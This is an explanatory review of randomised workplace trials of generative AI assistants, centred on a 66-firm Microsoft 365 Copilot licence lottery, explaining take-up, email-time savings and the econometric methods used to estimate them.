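# Randomised rollouts of generative AI assistants in office work: what the field experiments have found

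## The assistants, and what was known before they reached offices

A generative AI assistant for office work is a program that drafts, summarises and searches emails, meetings and documents. It relies on a large language model, which is software trained on huge amounts of text to generate new text. Employers began buying these assistants in 2023, usually with a licence for each member of staff. Some employers assigned the early licences at random, which let researchers measure the assistants' effects. The largest of these trials covered 7,137 workers at 66 firms.

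In these trials, the employer identifies workers who could use the assistant and randomly chooses which of them receive paid access, a method called random licence allocation. The workers who do not receive it are the control group. Because the two groups differ only by chance, the control group's working weeks show roughly what the licensed workers' weeks would have looked like without the tool. A licence has no effect if it is not used, so researchers also track take-up, which is how many of the licensed workers use the assistant and how often. Much of the evidence comes from usage logs, the time-stamped records that office software keeps of what a worker opens, edits, sends or attends.

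### What the assistant does, then and now

The 66-firm trial tested Microsoft 365 Copilot. When Microsoft (2023) announced it in March of that year, the company promoted it as connecting a language model to the worker's own calendar, emails, chats, documents and meetings. Copilot could draw on the email thread that was already open, while users of the ordinary ChatGPT of that time had to paste in any background the model needed.

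*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes what Microsoft's Copilot did in 2023 and 2024. Mostly, workers asked it for something and got back text to read, correct or throw away. In Teams, Microsoft's program for video meetings and chat, Copilot used the transcript of a call to produce a summary and a list of follow-up items. Someone who had lost track of the meeting could also ask what the others had discussed in the last ten minutes. In Outlook, the email program, it summarised long threads, flagged messages that needed a reply, answered questions about old mail and drafted new messages from a short instruction. In Word, it drafted text and answered questions about a document. Workers used the Excel and PowerPoint versions less.

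By late 2026 Copilot does much more. Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026) describes customers handing whole jobs to an agent, a program that carries out a series of steps by itself. Sales staff have it turn a quarter's account activity into a review presentation with a follow-up plan, and finance teams have it pull forecasts from several workbooks into a memo for the board. Spataro (2026), in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, announced further products named Autopilot, Workspaces and Code. Microsoft (2026) reports that since May 2026 organisations have registered more than 50 million agents in its system for managing them.

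It is less clear how much of this has reached ordinary office workers. Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) divides the November announcements into 215 features and lists only 76 as generally available, most of them for Microsoft's cloud platform and not for Word, Excel or Outlook. Autopilot, Workspaces and Code all required an early-access programme, an extra licence or both. In the survey of 20,000 AI-using workers behind Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index report* (2026), 16% belonged to the most advanced group, whose habits include running agents on multi-step work. Many people therefore probably still use the assistant much as they did in 2024. Still, the trials of 2023 and 2024 tested an earlier and narrower tool, and the hours they report apply to that version.

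### Experiments on chosen tasks

The first evidence came from experiments in which the researchers chose the tasks. Early in 2023, Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 453 college-educated professionals online, including marketers, grant writers and managers. Each completed two 20- to 30-minute writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Between the tasks, the researchers had a random half sign up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and told them they could use it on the second task. The other half signed up for an unrelated text editor, to keep the sign-up effort similar for both groups. Experienced people from the same occupations then graded the writing without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

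On the second task, the control group took 27 minutes on average and the ChatGPT group took 17. Grades were 18% higher with ChatGPT, and the people who had written poorly on the first task improved the most. Four in five of those offered the tool used it, and they mostly left the writing to ChatGPT. A third of the ChatGPT group reported handing in the tool's first output unedited, and those who did edit spent about three minutes on the task after pasting the text in.

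Noy and Zhang acknowledge that their tasks suited ChatGPT well. The writing was short and fairly generic, could be fully described in a brief instruction, and required no precise facts or knowledge of a particular company. Participants also earned bonuses for good text, whereas a salaried employee may gain more from visible effort or a personal style. Noy and Zhang expected the direct effect in real jobs to be somewhat smaller, and their follow-up surveys suggest one reason. Two months after the experiment, 42% of the former ChatGPT group had used it at work in the past week, against 27% of the control group. In an earlier follow-up, at two weeks, about a third of the non-users said it was no use in their job, mostly because it lacked knowledge of their own customers and products. An assistant with access to a worker's mail and files addresses part of that complaint, so Copilot is worth testing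 separately.

*Early LLM-based Tools for Enterprise Information Workers Likely Provide Meaningful Boosts* (2023), by Cambon, Hecht and colleagues at Microsoft, summarises eight studies of Copilot and related tools. The researchers disclose their conflict of interest and say they mainly chose tasks on which they expected the tools to help. In the study closest to ordinary office work, 147 freelancers, randomly assigned to work with or without Copilot, searched for information, summarised a meeting recording and wrote a blog post. According to Microsoft's published timings, the Copilot group took 29 minutes 42 seconds to complete all three tasks and the control group took 42 minutes 6 seconds. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

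On average, the same participants guessed that Copilot had saved them 36 minutes, three times the real saving of 12. If they were right, the tasks would have taken them about 66 minutes by hand, over 50% longer than the control group needed. This comparison is a reason for caution with every later study that relies on workers' own estimates of time saved, whether from a survey or a diary.

The most striking result in the set comes from the study with the weakest design. Microsoft employees had to write an email summarising a 35-minute meeting they had missed, using the recording and transcript. Those with Copilot took 11 minutes and those without took 43. The people without it presumably spent most of that time playing the recording, and their summaries were a little fuller, averaging 12.4 of 15 key details against 11.1 for the Copilot group. Assignment was not random. According to the technical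 report by Cambon and colleagues, 33 of the 57 participants had Copilot because their division had received it earlier, although Microsoft described the study as splitting 60 employees into two groups.

In another of the studies, researchers gave people a search tool based on GPT-3.5 and included a question they expected the tool to get wrong. When it gave a wrong answer, fewer than half of its users answered correctly.

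*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known experiment of the period, which examined that problem with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Three of the paper's authors were working at the firm or had worked there before. The working paper appeared in September 2023 and *Organization Science* published the final version in March 2026, but the experiment used GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023. Each consultant was randomly assigned to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

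About half the consultants developed a new shoe in 18 steps, from first ideas through market analysis to a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more steps and worked 25.1% faster, and human graders rated their answers about 32% higher. Consultants who had done worse on a preliminary task gained 31%, while those who had done better gained 11%, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026).

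The other half had to advise a fictional chief executive on which brand had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the right answer depended on details in the interview notes, which GPT-4 tended to miss. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants got it right, compared with 70.6% with GPT-4 and 60% with GPT-4 plus the introduction. The consultants with AI also finished sooner. Graders who did not know the correct answer found their reasoning more coherent, even where the recommendation was wrong, so speed and polish can be misleading measures of office work.

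Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the uneven boundary of what the model can do a "jagged technological frontier". Two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. The researchers tested and revised both exercises beforehand until each fell on the intended side. Neither result therefore estimates the model's effect on a consultant's normal week, which contains both kinds of task in proportions nobody has measured.

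### A support centre where output could be counted

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), an early study of people in their actual jobs, examined 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. Most were from outside the United States. From late 2020, some agents received a tool, based on a GPT model, that followed each conversation and suggested replies and links to technical documents. Agents could use, change or ignore the suggestions.

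After a small randomised pilot, the company stopped assigning the tool at random. Access was limited by a fixed licence budget and by places in a three-hour training session that only two people could lead. Managers chose which agents got the tool, making sure enough staff stayed on the chats. The chosen agents were already better at the job, resolving 2.0 chats an hour before they had the tool, against 1.7 for agents who never got it. With the tool, they resolved 2.5. Comparing 2.5 with 1.7 would overstate the tool's effect, because part of that gap existed before they had it.

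Brynjolfsson and colleagues dealt with this by comparing changes instead of levels, a method called difference-in-differences. They compared the change in each agent's output after access with the change over the same months among agents without it, and found a gain of 15%. For less skilled and less experienced agents, the gain was around 30%. The best agents got slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell slightly. The method assumes that both groups would have changed alike without the tool, which would have needed much less defence if access had been assigned by lottery.

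This is strong evidence that a language model can raise output in a real job, but the job was unusually well suited to the test. Agents did one kind of work all day, and the company already counted the results. They worked individually, so one agent's output did not depend on another's. The suggestions also appeared on the screen automatically, whereas an office worker with a new Copilot licence has to think of something to ask it.

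### From a faster task to a changed job

Dillon and colleagues make this last point about laboratory studies in general. Participants in these studies work on a single task, with a suitable tool that they are told to use. At work, people have to find out for themselves which parts of the job the tool helps with, and then change their habits. Some never will, and others will use it where it does harm, as many of the consultants did with the brand question despite years of experience with that kind of work.

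Most jobs also mix tasks that an assistant speeds up with tasks that it doesn't. If an assistant cuts the time for certain tasks by 29%, the figure from Microsoft's study of 147 freelancers, and those tasks fill a fifth of a 40-hour week, a worker who uses it every time saves 0.29 × 0.2 × 40, or about 2.3 hours. A worker who remembers to use it half the time saves under 1.2 hours, or 3% of the week. The one-fifth and one-half shares are invented for illustration, but any realistic shares will shrink the headline figure in the same way. Some of the savings also depend on circumstances that seldom arise. A worker gains the half-hour on a missed meeting only if they would otherwise have sat through the recording, and many people would have asked a colleague instead.

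In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) reviewed the available studies and found productivity gains of roughly 20 to 60% in controlled experiments and 15 to 30% in field experiments. More than 70% of the experimental studies used simple, well-defined tasks. The two sets of studies also differ in their tools and occupations, so the gap between the ranges is only a rough guide to how much smaller the gains are in the workplace than in the laboratory.

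Even when an assistant does save time, the effect on output depends on how workers use that time. A worker who clears the inbox half an hour early might write another report, check the existing one more carefully, or go home. In late 2023 Microsoft surveyed 297 early Copilot users, who reported saving 14 minutes a day on average. It asked only those who reported saving more than 30 minutes a day, 22% of the sample or about 65 people, what they did with the time. Of these, 53% named focused work and 16% named more meetings, the next most common answer.

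## How a random allocation of licences shows what a tool does

Seasonal changes in workload can distort the simplest test of an assistant, which is to compare the same people's work before and after they get it. In 2024 Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, tested an assistant that suggests replies, using 5,940 customer-service agents with less than a year in the job. According to *Generative AI in Action* (2026), the trial ran from 23 January to 19 February, a period that included the Lunar New Year. A before-and-after comparison would have mixed up the effects of the assistant and the holiday. But the agents whom Alibaba had randomly left without the assistant worked through the same holiday, so their results show the effect of the season alone.

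Researchers who test a tool in real workplaces give up the control they would have in a laboratory. They can't make licensed workers use the tool, keep the control group away from other tools or stop people leaving, and much of the method deals with these problems.

### The pool, the lottery and the records

Random allocation requires more suitable workers than licences. When Copilot was new, each firm could buy at most 300 licences. Dillon and colleagues report that Microsoft's marketing team recruited firms for the 66-firm trial on the understanding that each would allocate at least 50 of its licences by lot. Microsoft also asked the firms to find at least two workers for every licence in the lottery.

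Each firm chose its own pool of workers. Some used a single department, and others drew on many parts of the company. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) covers the same trial at an earlier stage, when it included 56 firms. It reports that most firms kept their highest-priority workers out of the pool because everyone in it had only an even chance of a licence. The lottery makes the licensed workers and the control group alike, but it does not make the pool typical of office workers. The results describe workers whom large firms interested in the tool considered suitable for it but could leave without it.

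Each firm then drew lots among its own workers, so every licensed worker could be compared with unlicensed workers at the same employer. If Microsoft had instead given licences to some whole firms and not to others, a difference in email habits between, say, a bank and a builder could have been mistaken for an effect of Copilot.

Researchers can check whether the draw produced similar groups by comparing their behaviour before anyone had a licence. In the 66-firm trial, workers who would later get licences averaged 11.6 hours of email a week in that period, and the control group averaged 11.7. Dillon and colleagues compared the groups on 25 such measures and found no significant differences. The two largest gaps were at the usual 5% threshold, which is about what chance would produce in 25 comparisons.

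The usage logs for the trial begin on 5 May 2023, at least four months before any firm allocated licences, and continue for up to 24 weeks afterwards. Alibaba's trial lasted four weeks, and the company gave the assistant to all its agents the day after the trial ended. Employers are more willing to ask staff to wait a month than half a year, but a month shows little about whether people keep using a tool after the novelty wears off.

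The last step is to compare how much each group changed. In an invented example, licensed workers averaged 11.5 hours of email a week before the allocation and 10.1 after it, while the control group went from 11.9 to 11.7. The licensed workers' time fell by 1.4 hours and the control group's by 0.2, so the estimated effect is a saving of 1.2 hours. Comparing only the later figures would overstate the saving at 1.6 hours, because it would include the 0.4-hour gap that existed before the allocation.

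This is difference-in-differences, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues needed at the support centre because managers had chosen who got the tool. After a lottery, a plain comparison of later averages is already unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average if the firm could repeat the draw many times. Earlier data still make the estimate more precise, because measuring each worker against their own past removes lasting differences between workers. Those differences were large in the 66-firm trial, where usual email time had a standard deviation of 6.8 hours. In a firm with 50 licensed workers and 50 controls, they alone would give a plain comparison a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of about 1.4 hours, which is larger than the saving in the example.

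### The estimating equation

To make this comparison for thousands of workers at once, Dillon and colleagues use a regression, which splits each worker's weekly figure into several parts:

$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \delta_m + \gamma_{f,\tau} + \beta\,(Z_i \times \text{Post}_{ft}) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

- $Y_{it}$ is the outcome for worker $i$ in week $t$, such as hours spent on email.
- $\alpha_i$ is the worker effect, that person's own usual level. Because of this term, someone who has always spent 20 hours a week on email does not count as evidence about Copilot.
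- $\delta_m$ is the calendar-month effect, which covers anything that raised or lowered the figure for everyone in a particular month, such as summer holidays.
- $\gamma_{f,\tau}$ is the firm-by-event-month effect. Event months run from the date when firm $f$ allocated its licences, so the same event month might be October at one firm and March at another. Each firm has its own value for each event month, shared by its licensed workers and its controls. A reorganisation or a busy quarter at one firm falls under this term.
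- $Z_i$ is 1 for a worker who drew a licence and 0 for a control. $\text{Post}_{ft}$ is 0 before the firm's allocation and 1 afterwards. Their product is therefore 1 only for licensed workers in the weeks after they got the licence.
- $\beta$ is the number the researchers want: the average change that came with a licence.
- $\varepsilon_{it}$ is everything else that made the week unusual for that worker, such as illness or a deadline.

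Because $\gamma_{f,\tau}$ captures firm-wide changes over time, the estimate of $\beta$ comes only from comparing changes in licensed workers' habits with changes in those of control workers at the same firm in the same months.

A second version of the equation replaces the single $\beta$ with a separate coefficient for each event month, measured against the month just before the allocation. Estimates for earlier months should be close to zero because nobody had a licence yet, and a clear trend in them would suggest that the groups were already diverging. Estimates for the months after the allocation show whether the effect grows or fades.

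Firms joined the 66-firm trial at different times between September 2023 and April 2024. Staggered starts can distort the results when everyone eventually gets the tool, because workers who already have it become the comparison group for those who get it later, even though their habits may still be changing. One of three trials of GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code to programmers, had such a schedule. DX's *Copilot's impact on productivity* describes how an unnamed company gave the tool to all its developers over two months, with some teams starting six weeks before others. Each firm in the 66-firm trial had its own control group throughout, so this problem did not arise.

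### The effect of access and the effect of use

The equation compares everyone randomly given a licence, including those who never opened the tool, with the control group. The result is the effect of having access to the tool, which economists call the intention-to-treat effect. It is the relevant figure for an employer who wants to know how licences would affect a similar group of staff, some of whom won't use them.

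The effect of use, or local average treatment effect, is the estimated effect on workers who use the tool because they were given a licence. Researchers can't find it by comparing users with non-users, since workers choose whether to use the tool and those who do may differ in many other ways. Instead they scale up the effect of access:

$$\text{effect of use} = \frac{\text{effect of access}}{\text{share of licensed workers who use it} - \text{share of controls who use it}}$$

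Suppose a firm randomly gives licences to 100 workers, no control worker gets one, and the licensed workers save an average of 1.2 hours a week each, or 120 hours in total. The saving per user depends on whom the researchers count as a user. Suppose also that 80 of the 100 open the tool at least once, 40 of those 80 use it regularly, and five of those 40 open it every week.

| Who counts as a user | Users | Hours saved per user | Assumption about everyone else |
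|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who ever opened the tool | 80 | 120 ÷ 80 = 1.5 | The 20 who never opened it saved nothing |
| Regular users | 40 | 120 ÷ 40 = 3.0 | The 40 occasional users saved nothing either |
| Those who used it every week | 5 | 120 ÷ 5 = 24 | The other 75 users saved nothing |

The lottery and the total saving are the same in every row. The 24-hour saving in the last row is absurd, because the average worker in the 66-firm trial spent only half that time on email to begin with. The formula gives that figure if the researchers credit the whole saving to five people.

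The assumption in the right-hand column, called the exclusion restriction, is that winning the lottery changes a worker's outcome only by making that worker a user, as the researchers define the term. Miranda (2026), in *On the falsification of instrumental variable models for heterogeneous treatment effects*, writes it as $Y_i(x, z) = Y_i(x)$, where $x$ is whether worker $i$ counts as a user and $z$ is the result of the draw. For a given $x$, $z$ must make no difference to the outcome.

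The assumption is easy to believe if any use counts, because a worker who never opens an assistant can hardly save time with it, but it is much harder to believe if only regular use counts. If the 40 occasional users in the example each saved 0.6 hours, they account for 24 of the 120 hours. The regular users then saved the other 96 hours, or 2.4 hours each instead of 3.0. If the occasional users saved as much as the regular ones, the true figure is 1.5. If they lost time struggling with an unfamiliar tool, the true figure is above 3.0.

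This matters for the 66-firm trial, where the email estimates are 1.3 hours for access and 3.6 hours for use in at least half of the weeks. Over 90% of the licensed workers tried Copilot at least once, so, as Dillon and colleagues note, an estimate that counted any use would be very close to the effect of access. They reasonably chose the stricter threshold to learn about habitual users, but the larger estimate depends on an assumption that is unlikely to be exactly true.

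Economists faced this problem in studies of schooling long before AI office assistants existed. People who grow up near a college are more likely to attend one, so researchers have used distance from a college somewhat like a lottery to estimate how much a degree raises pay. But living nearby may also lead someone to study for two years and leave without a degree, which can also raise their pay. *Instrument Validity for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (2020) uses data of this kind to show how replacing years of schooling with a yes-or-no measure of whether someone has a four-year degree can make the estimate wrong, however large the sample.

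Rose and Shem-Tov (2021), in *On Recoding Ordered Treatments as Binary Indicators*, show that a yes-or-no measure of use is safe if the lottery moves people only from no use to some use, and never from some use to more. This condition always holds when researchers count any use and the control group cannot get the tool. The estimate is then an average over everyone whom the licence turned into a user, light and heavy users together. The condition can fail when controls can get licences. For example, a worker who wins a licence in October but would otherwise have found one by March counts as a user either way, even though the lottery gave them more months of use.

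In 1995 the economists Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens recommended the alternative of dividing by the average amount of use, which avoids the cut-off. *Bridging Methodologies* (2024), a review of their work, explains that the result is a weighted average of the effects of each additional step of use. Suppose that the regular users in the example opened the tool in 90% of weeks and the occasional users in 30%. The average licensed worker, counting those who never used it, then opened it in 48% of weeks. Dividing 1.2 by 0.48 gives a saving of 2.5 hours for going from never using the tool to using it every week. This method allows for occasional users having saved time, but Rose and Shem-Tov consider averages of this type hard to interpret too. The first few uses may save far more than later ones, and heavier users contribute to more of the steps.

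The exclusion restriction can also fail for reasons unrelated to the cut-off. Some firms trained the workers who received licences, and a session on handling email might help someone who never opens Copilot afterwards. Workers who lose the draw may be annoyed and put in less effort.

Data can sometimes disprove the assumption that a licence affects only regular users, though they can't prove it. Miranda derives general tests, but simple counts can show the basic idea. Suppose that 60 of 100 licensed workers are not regular users, and that 30 of those 60 spend under five hours a week on email. If the licence made no difference to them, they would have spent under five hours without it too. Because the draw was random, about 30 of every 100 control workers should be people of the same kind. At least about 30 of every 100 controls should therefore spend under five hours. If only 20 do, and the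 samples are large enough to rule out chance, the licence must have affected people who are not regular users. If 35 do, the assumption could still be false, because the licence could have affected some of those people and still produced that count.

### Control workers who have AI anyway, and people who leave

ChatGPT had been available to the public for nearly a year when the 66-firm trial began, and control workers were free to use it. The trial therefore measures the effect of adding Copilot to whatever other tools workers were using. If control workers drafted many of their emails with ChatGPT, the estimate will be smaller than the effect of having an AI assistant rather than none. Scaling by take-up can't correct for this, because the logs didn't record the use of other companies' tools.

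Some control workers in the 66-firm trial also obtained Copilot licences. The formula accounts for this by subtracting their share. If 10 of 100 controls had become regular users in the earlier example, and the difference between the groups was still 1.2 hours, the effect of regular use would be 1.2 ÷ (0.40 − 0.10), or 4.0 hours. The effect of access would still be 1.2 hours, but it would understate the effect of licences on people who would otherwise have none.

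Removing control workers who go out of their way to get a licence would make the two groups less comparable. These workers are probably unusually keen, and equally keen people would remain in the licensed group, where nobody can identify them. Cui, Demirer and colleagues, who ran the trials of GitHub Copilot, faced this problem at Microsoft, where ten control developers adopted the tool before the company lifted the restriction on the control group. The researchers kept those ten in the sample, but dropped one person who had adopted the tool before the experiment started and 16 who had switched organisations.

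Departures distort the results only if the tool affects who leaves. Bloom and Moore (2026), in *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, registered a study of sales and support staff at a large technology firm that treats departures as an outcome. If weaker sellers quit after getting an assistant, the average performance of those who stay rises even though nobody has improved, and Bloom and Moore want to separate that effect from learning.

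Two more firms agreed to join the 66-firm trial but never carried out the draw, and Dillon and colleagues left them out. Five others ended the experiment before the 24 weeks were up. When a firm leaves, the trial loses both its licensed workers and its controls, so the comparison within the remaining firms is still fair. But if the firms that left early were the ones where Copilot had disappointed, the estimates for the last weeks would be too favourable.

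### Drawing lots for workers or for teams

An office worker's use of an assistant can affect colleagues who have no access, which is called a spillover. A licensed worker might share Copilot's summary of a meeting with a teammate in the control group, saving the teammate time too. The control group then improves, and the trial understates the tool's effect. Licensed workers might also send more and longer emails because writing them has become easy, leaving their unlicensed colleagues with more to read. The control group then does worse, and the trial overstates the benefit.

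Giving licences to whole teams keeps most spillovers inside the group that has the tool. It also lets a trial detect changes that need several people at once, such as replacing a weekly meeting with a summary. In the 66-firm trial, the median worker had only one close colleague with Copilot, so few teams could try that. Dillon and colleagues could still compare people who had many licensed colleagues with people who had few, because the draw was random within each group. However, the number of licensed colleagues was not random, and even in the higher half, an average of just 37% of a worker's close colleagues had licences.

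Team lotteries give less precise estimates than individual ones. Teammates share a manager, a workload and deadlines, so ten people from one team provide less information than ten from different teams. If teams have $n$ people and a fraction $\rho$ of the variation in the outcome lies between teams, the variance of the estimate is $1 + (n-1)\rho$ times what it would be in an individual lottery. For teams of ten and $\rho = 0.1$, the factor is 1.9, so a trial of 1,000 workers in 100 teams is about as informative as one that draws lots for 526 individuals.

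Whether to draw lots for individuals or groups depends on how people work. Alibaba's agents handle their own chats, so drawing lots for individuals has few drawbacks. Sales staff are harder to separate because a customer may talk to several of them. In the trial that Bloom and Moore are studying, the firm drew lots among thousands of employees but kept everyone a given customer spoke to in the same group. Otherwise, a worker without the assistant might close a sale that a colleague with the assistant had prepared. Grouping staff this way prevents spillovers through customers, but employees in different groups can still learn from each other.

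### How much chance is left

The 66-firm trial produced over 313,000 weekly records of email time from 6,441 workers. Treating these records as independent would make the estimates look much more certain than they are. One person's weeks resemble each other, and people at the same firm experience the same events and get the same level of encouragement to use Copilot. If Copilot worked unusually well at one firm, the results of several hundred people there might reflect a single shared cause.

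Dillon and colleagues therefore cluster their standard errors by firm. This allows for correlation among records from the same firm, so the uncertainty reflects 66 firms rather than hundreds of thousands of weekly records. Because the firms randomised individual workers, clustering by worker could be defended if the question concerned only these 66 firms. Clustering by firm is safer for estimating what to expect at other firms.

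The earlier report calculated its standard errors differently, allowing for links between one worker's nearby weeks but not between colleagues. In it, Dillon and colleagues estimated that a licence reduced the number of emails a worker opened by 9.3 a week, with a standard error of 0.8. The later version gives 7.3, with a standard error of 1.7. The later sample had ten more firms, which would normally make the standard error smaller, so the new method is probably the main reason the standard error doubled. The estimated reduction is still more than four times its standard error. The earlier report also found a small but statistically significant drop in the number of conversations that licensed workers replied to, but in the later version that drop is smaller than its standard error.

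Testing many outcomes also raises the risk of finding an effect that isn't there. By the usual standard of statistical significance, a tool with no effect has a 5% chance of appearing to affect any given outcome. The main results of the 66-firm trial cover 14 outcomes. If these were independent, a tool with no effect would have a 51% chance of appearing to affect at least one of them ($1 - 0.95^{14}$).

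Dillon and colleagues correct for this with q-values, which account for the number of tests they ran. If they accept every result with a q-value below 0.05, they should expect no more than about 5% of the accepted results to be false. The correction changes some conclusions. For example, regular users of Copilot completed an estimated 0.026 more co-written documents a week (standard error 0.011), a difference that is statistically significant only before the correction.

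A correction works only if it covers every outcome the researchers examined, including those they found uninteresting. Registering the outcomes in advance helps ensure this. Bloom and Moore registered theirs in May 2026, after the firm had run the experiment in 2024 and 2025, and two of the listed outcomes repeat analyses the firm had already done. Their registration limits what they can choose to emphasise from now on, but it did not limit the firm's earlier choices.

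### What to measure

A lottery makes a comparison fair whatever outcome the researchers choose, so that choice largely determines what a trial can reveal. Usage logs cover every worker every week, require no effort from anyone and exist for the period before the trial. But they record actions, which researchers have to convert into time. In the 66-firm trial, an email session starts when a worker opens a message and continues until 15 minutes pass without another one. This measure therefore counts ten minutes of spreadsheet work between two messages as time on email. The earlier report instead added up the time that workers spent reading each message. Neither method is wrong, but they define time on email so differently that the average control worker spent 2.8 hours a week on it by the reading-time method and 11.7 by the session method.

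Logs also record only what happens inside the software. Ten of the 66 firms mostly held their video meetings in other companies' programs, so Dillon and colleagues had to exclude those firms from the meeting results. To protect privacy, the researchers saw none of the content. The logs can show that someone finished with their inbox sooner, but not whether the replies were good or what the person did next.

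Surveys and diaries cover things that logs miss, such as work on paper, conversations in the corridor and whether people like the tool. However, people misremember, and some of their answers can't be compared with a control group's. Both groups can report how many hours they spent on email last week, but only people with the tool can say how much time it saved them. To answer, they have to imagine the week they would have had without it. The freelancers in Microsoft's early study guessed three times the real saving, even though they had just finished the tasks.

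Counted output is closer to what an employer pays for. Alibaba's agents handled about 2.56 million chats during the trial. The counts DX lists from the GitHub Copilot trials include pull requests, which are bundles of code changes that programmers submit for review. Bloom and Moore's study uses the share of sales pitches that succeed. Counts ignore the size and quality of each item, so a programmer who splits one change into two pull requests appears twice as productive. Most office jobs have no natural unit to count, so the 66-firm trial, which covered a mix of occupations, measured time instead.

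Graders who don't know which group produced a report or an email can judge aspects of its quality that counts miss, but grading is expensive, so it mostly suits short, standard tasks. Graders can also mistake polish for substance, as they did with some of the consultants' wrong recommendations. Customers' ratings are cheaper and come from the people the work is for, but most customers don't leave one. Alibaba collected about 390,000 ratings, roughly one for every seven chats. If the assistant changed which customers left a rating, for instance by calming the angriest ones, the average score could change even if the typical chat was no better.

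## The 66-firm Copilot experiment: take-up and email time

In the 66-firm trial, a Copilot licence reduced the average worker's email time by 1.4 hours a week, or 12%. Workers who used the tool saved about two hours a week, or 17%. Dillon and colleagues report these figures in the November 2025 revision of their paper, which *American Economic Review: Insights* listed as forthcoming in mid-November 2026.

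Earlier versions of the paper gave the saving for users as half an hour, 3 hours and 3.6 hours a week. All of these figures come from the same experiment and differ mainly because the researchers changed how they measured email time and whom they counted as a user.

### Who took part

The trial ran from September 2023 to October 2024. According to Dillon and colleagues, Microsoft invited only very large firms, most of them multinationals. Each firm could equip only a small fraction of its office staff, because licences were capped at 300. The firms' lottery pools ranged from 68 workers to more than 500. In total, 3,684 workers drew a licence and 3,453 did not.

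Of the 56 firms that had joined by the January 2025 report, nine were in telecommunications, eight in professional services, seven in banking and finance, and three in government and public services. Most of the workers were in the United States or Europe, and all of them used Microsoft's office programs heavily. At firms that provided job titles, the workers were mostly early- or mid-career staff such as analysts and project managers.

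Microsoft asked the firms to keep to the random allocation for six months, to give workers time to find uses for the tool and change their habits. The firms did not require licensed workers to use Copilot for any particular task. Some firms offered training, but the researchers don't know which ones or what it covered.

### How often people used Copilot

Dillon and colleagues found from usage logs that the average licensed worker used Copilot in 41% of the weeks after getting it. A week counted if the worker made at least one request, so this figure doesn't measure how heavily they used it within a week. About 10% of licensed workers never used Copilot, and only 1.6% used it every week.

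Use was highest at the start, when 55% of licensed workers tried Copilot in a single week. Dillon and colleagues put this down to curiosity and the introductory training. In the last two months, weekly use stayed at about 37%. People used Copilot most in Teams, mainly for meetings, then in Outlook, and less in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Licensed workers spent as long in meetings as the control group, so the measurable time saving came from a less popular use.

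The differences between firms were even larger. Licensed workers used Copilot in an average of 6.3% of weeks at one firm and 75% at another. Dillon and colleagues tested how well various facts about workers predicted their use. The table gives the share of the variation in use between workers that each set of facts explains.

| What the researchers knew about the worker | Share of variation explained |
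|---|---|
| Industry | 4.5% |
| Industry and the month the firm started | 11.5% |
| Own email, meeting and document habits before the trial | 11.8% |
| Firm | 25.6% |
| Firm, own habits and share of close colleagues with a licence | 29.5% |

The firm someone worked for explained more than twice as much of the variation in take-up as how that person worked. If firms made no difference, 66 of them would appear to explain less than 2% of the variation among 3,684 workers by chance, so the number of firms does not account for this result.

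It is harder to say why take-up was higher at some firms. Training and encouragement from managers may explain it, but the logs don't record either. Firms also chose their own pools of workers, so a firm with high take-up may have picked people whose work suited the tool. Workers' earlier habits should capture some of that difference, and they add little to the prediction of take-up once the firm is known, but habits in three programs describe a job only crudely. The figures therefore don't establish that the firm at 6.3% could have reached 75% with better training.

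Other things being equal, the share of weeks in which workers used Copilot was 2 to 3 percentage points lower for every 100 additional emails they read per week, and about one point higher for each extra weekly hour they spent in Teams meetings. Having the median proportion of close colleagues with licences (12%), rather than none, predicted an increase of less than one percentage point.

These rates come from an early version of the tool and workers with little experience of similar tools, so they may be lower than today's. They may also be too high for firms in general, because every firm in the trial wanted Copilot early and some may have put forward their more enthusiastic staff.

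### How the logs turn opened emails into hours

Versions of the paper since April 2025 define email time as the total length of a worker's Outlook sessions each week. A session continues as long as the worker opens another email within 15 minutes. Otherwise, it ends when the worker leaves the last message, or after 15 minutes if that message stays open longer.

The 15-minute rule has a large effect on the results. Suppose a worker opens three emails at 9:00, 9:12 and 9:24, reads each for one minute and works on a spreadsheet in between. No gap is longer than 15 minutes, so this counts as one 25-minute session. If a Copilot summary means the worker doesn't need to open the middle email, the gap between the other two is 23 minutes, so they count as two one-minute sessions. Measured email time falls from 25 minutes to 2, although the worker has spent only one minute less reading email and has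 done the same work on the spreadsheet.

The example is invented and extreme, but the trial's results suggest that something like it may have happened. In the May 2025 version, a licence reduced the number of emails workers opened by about 5% and their session time by 11%, or 77 minutes a week. If the whole reduction came from the seven or so emails a week that licensed workers no longer opened, each would account for more than ten minutes, compared with an average of between four and five minutes of session time across all emails. Some of the difference is surely real work, because sessions also include writing replies and looking for old messages, and Copilot helps with both. The logs can't separate the time spent on those tasks from time spent on other work, such as the spreadsheet in the example.

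Sessions depend on opened emails, so they would also miss time that a worker spends asking Copilot about the inbox in its separate chat window. If workers do this, part of the measured saving is email time that has moved to the chat window.

The logs probably include most of the workers' work email, since 6,996 of the 7,137 used Outlook regularly before the trial. The researchers capped extreme values at the 99th percentile and dropped the two weeks around New Year, when hardly anyone was working.

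### Less time on email, about the same number of replies

Before the trial, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week in email sessions, more than a quarter of normal working time. The two-hour weekly saving on email reported in the revised abstract by Dillon and colleagues is for Copilot users in the second half of the six-month trial, when the novelty had worn off.

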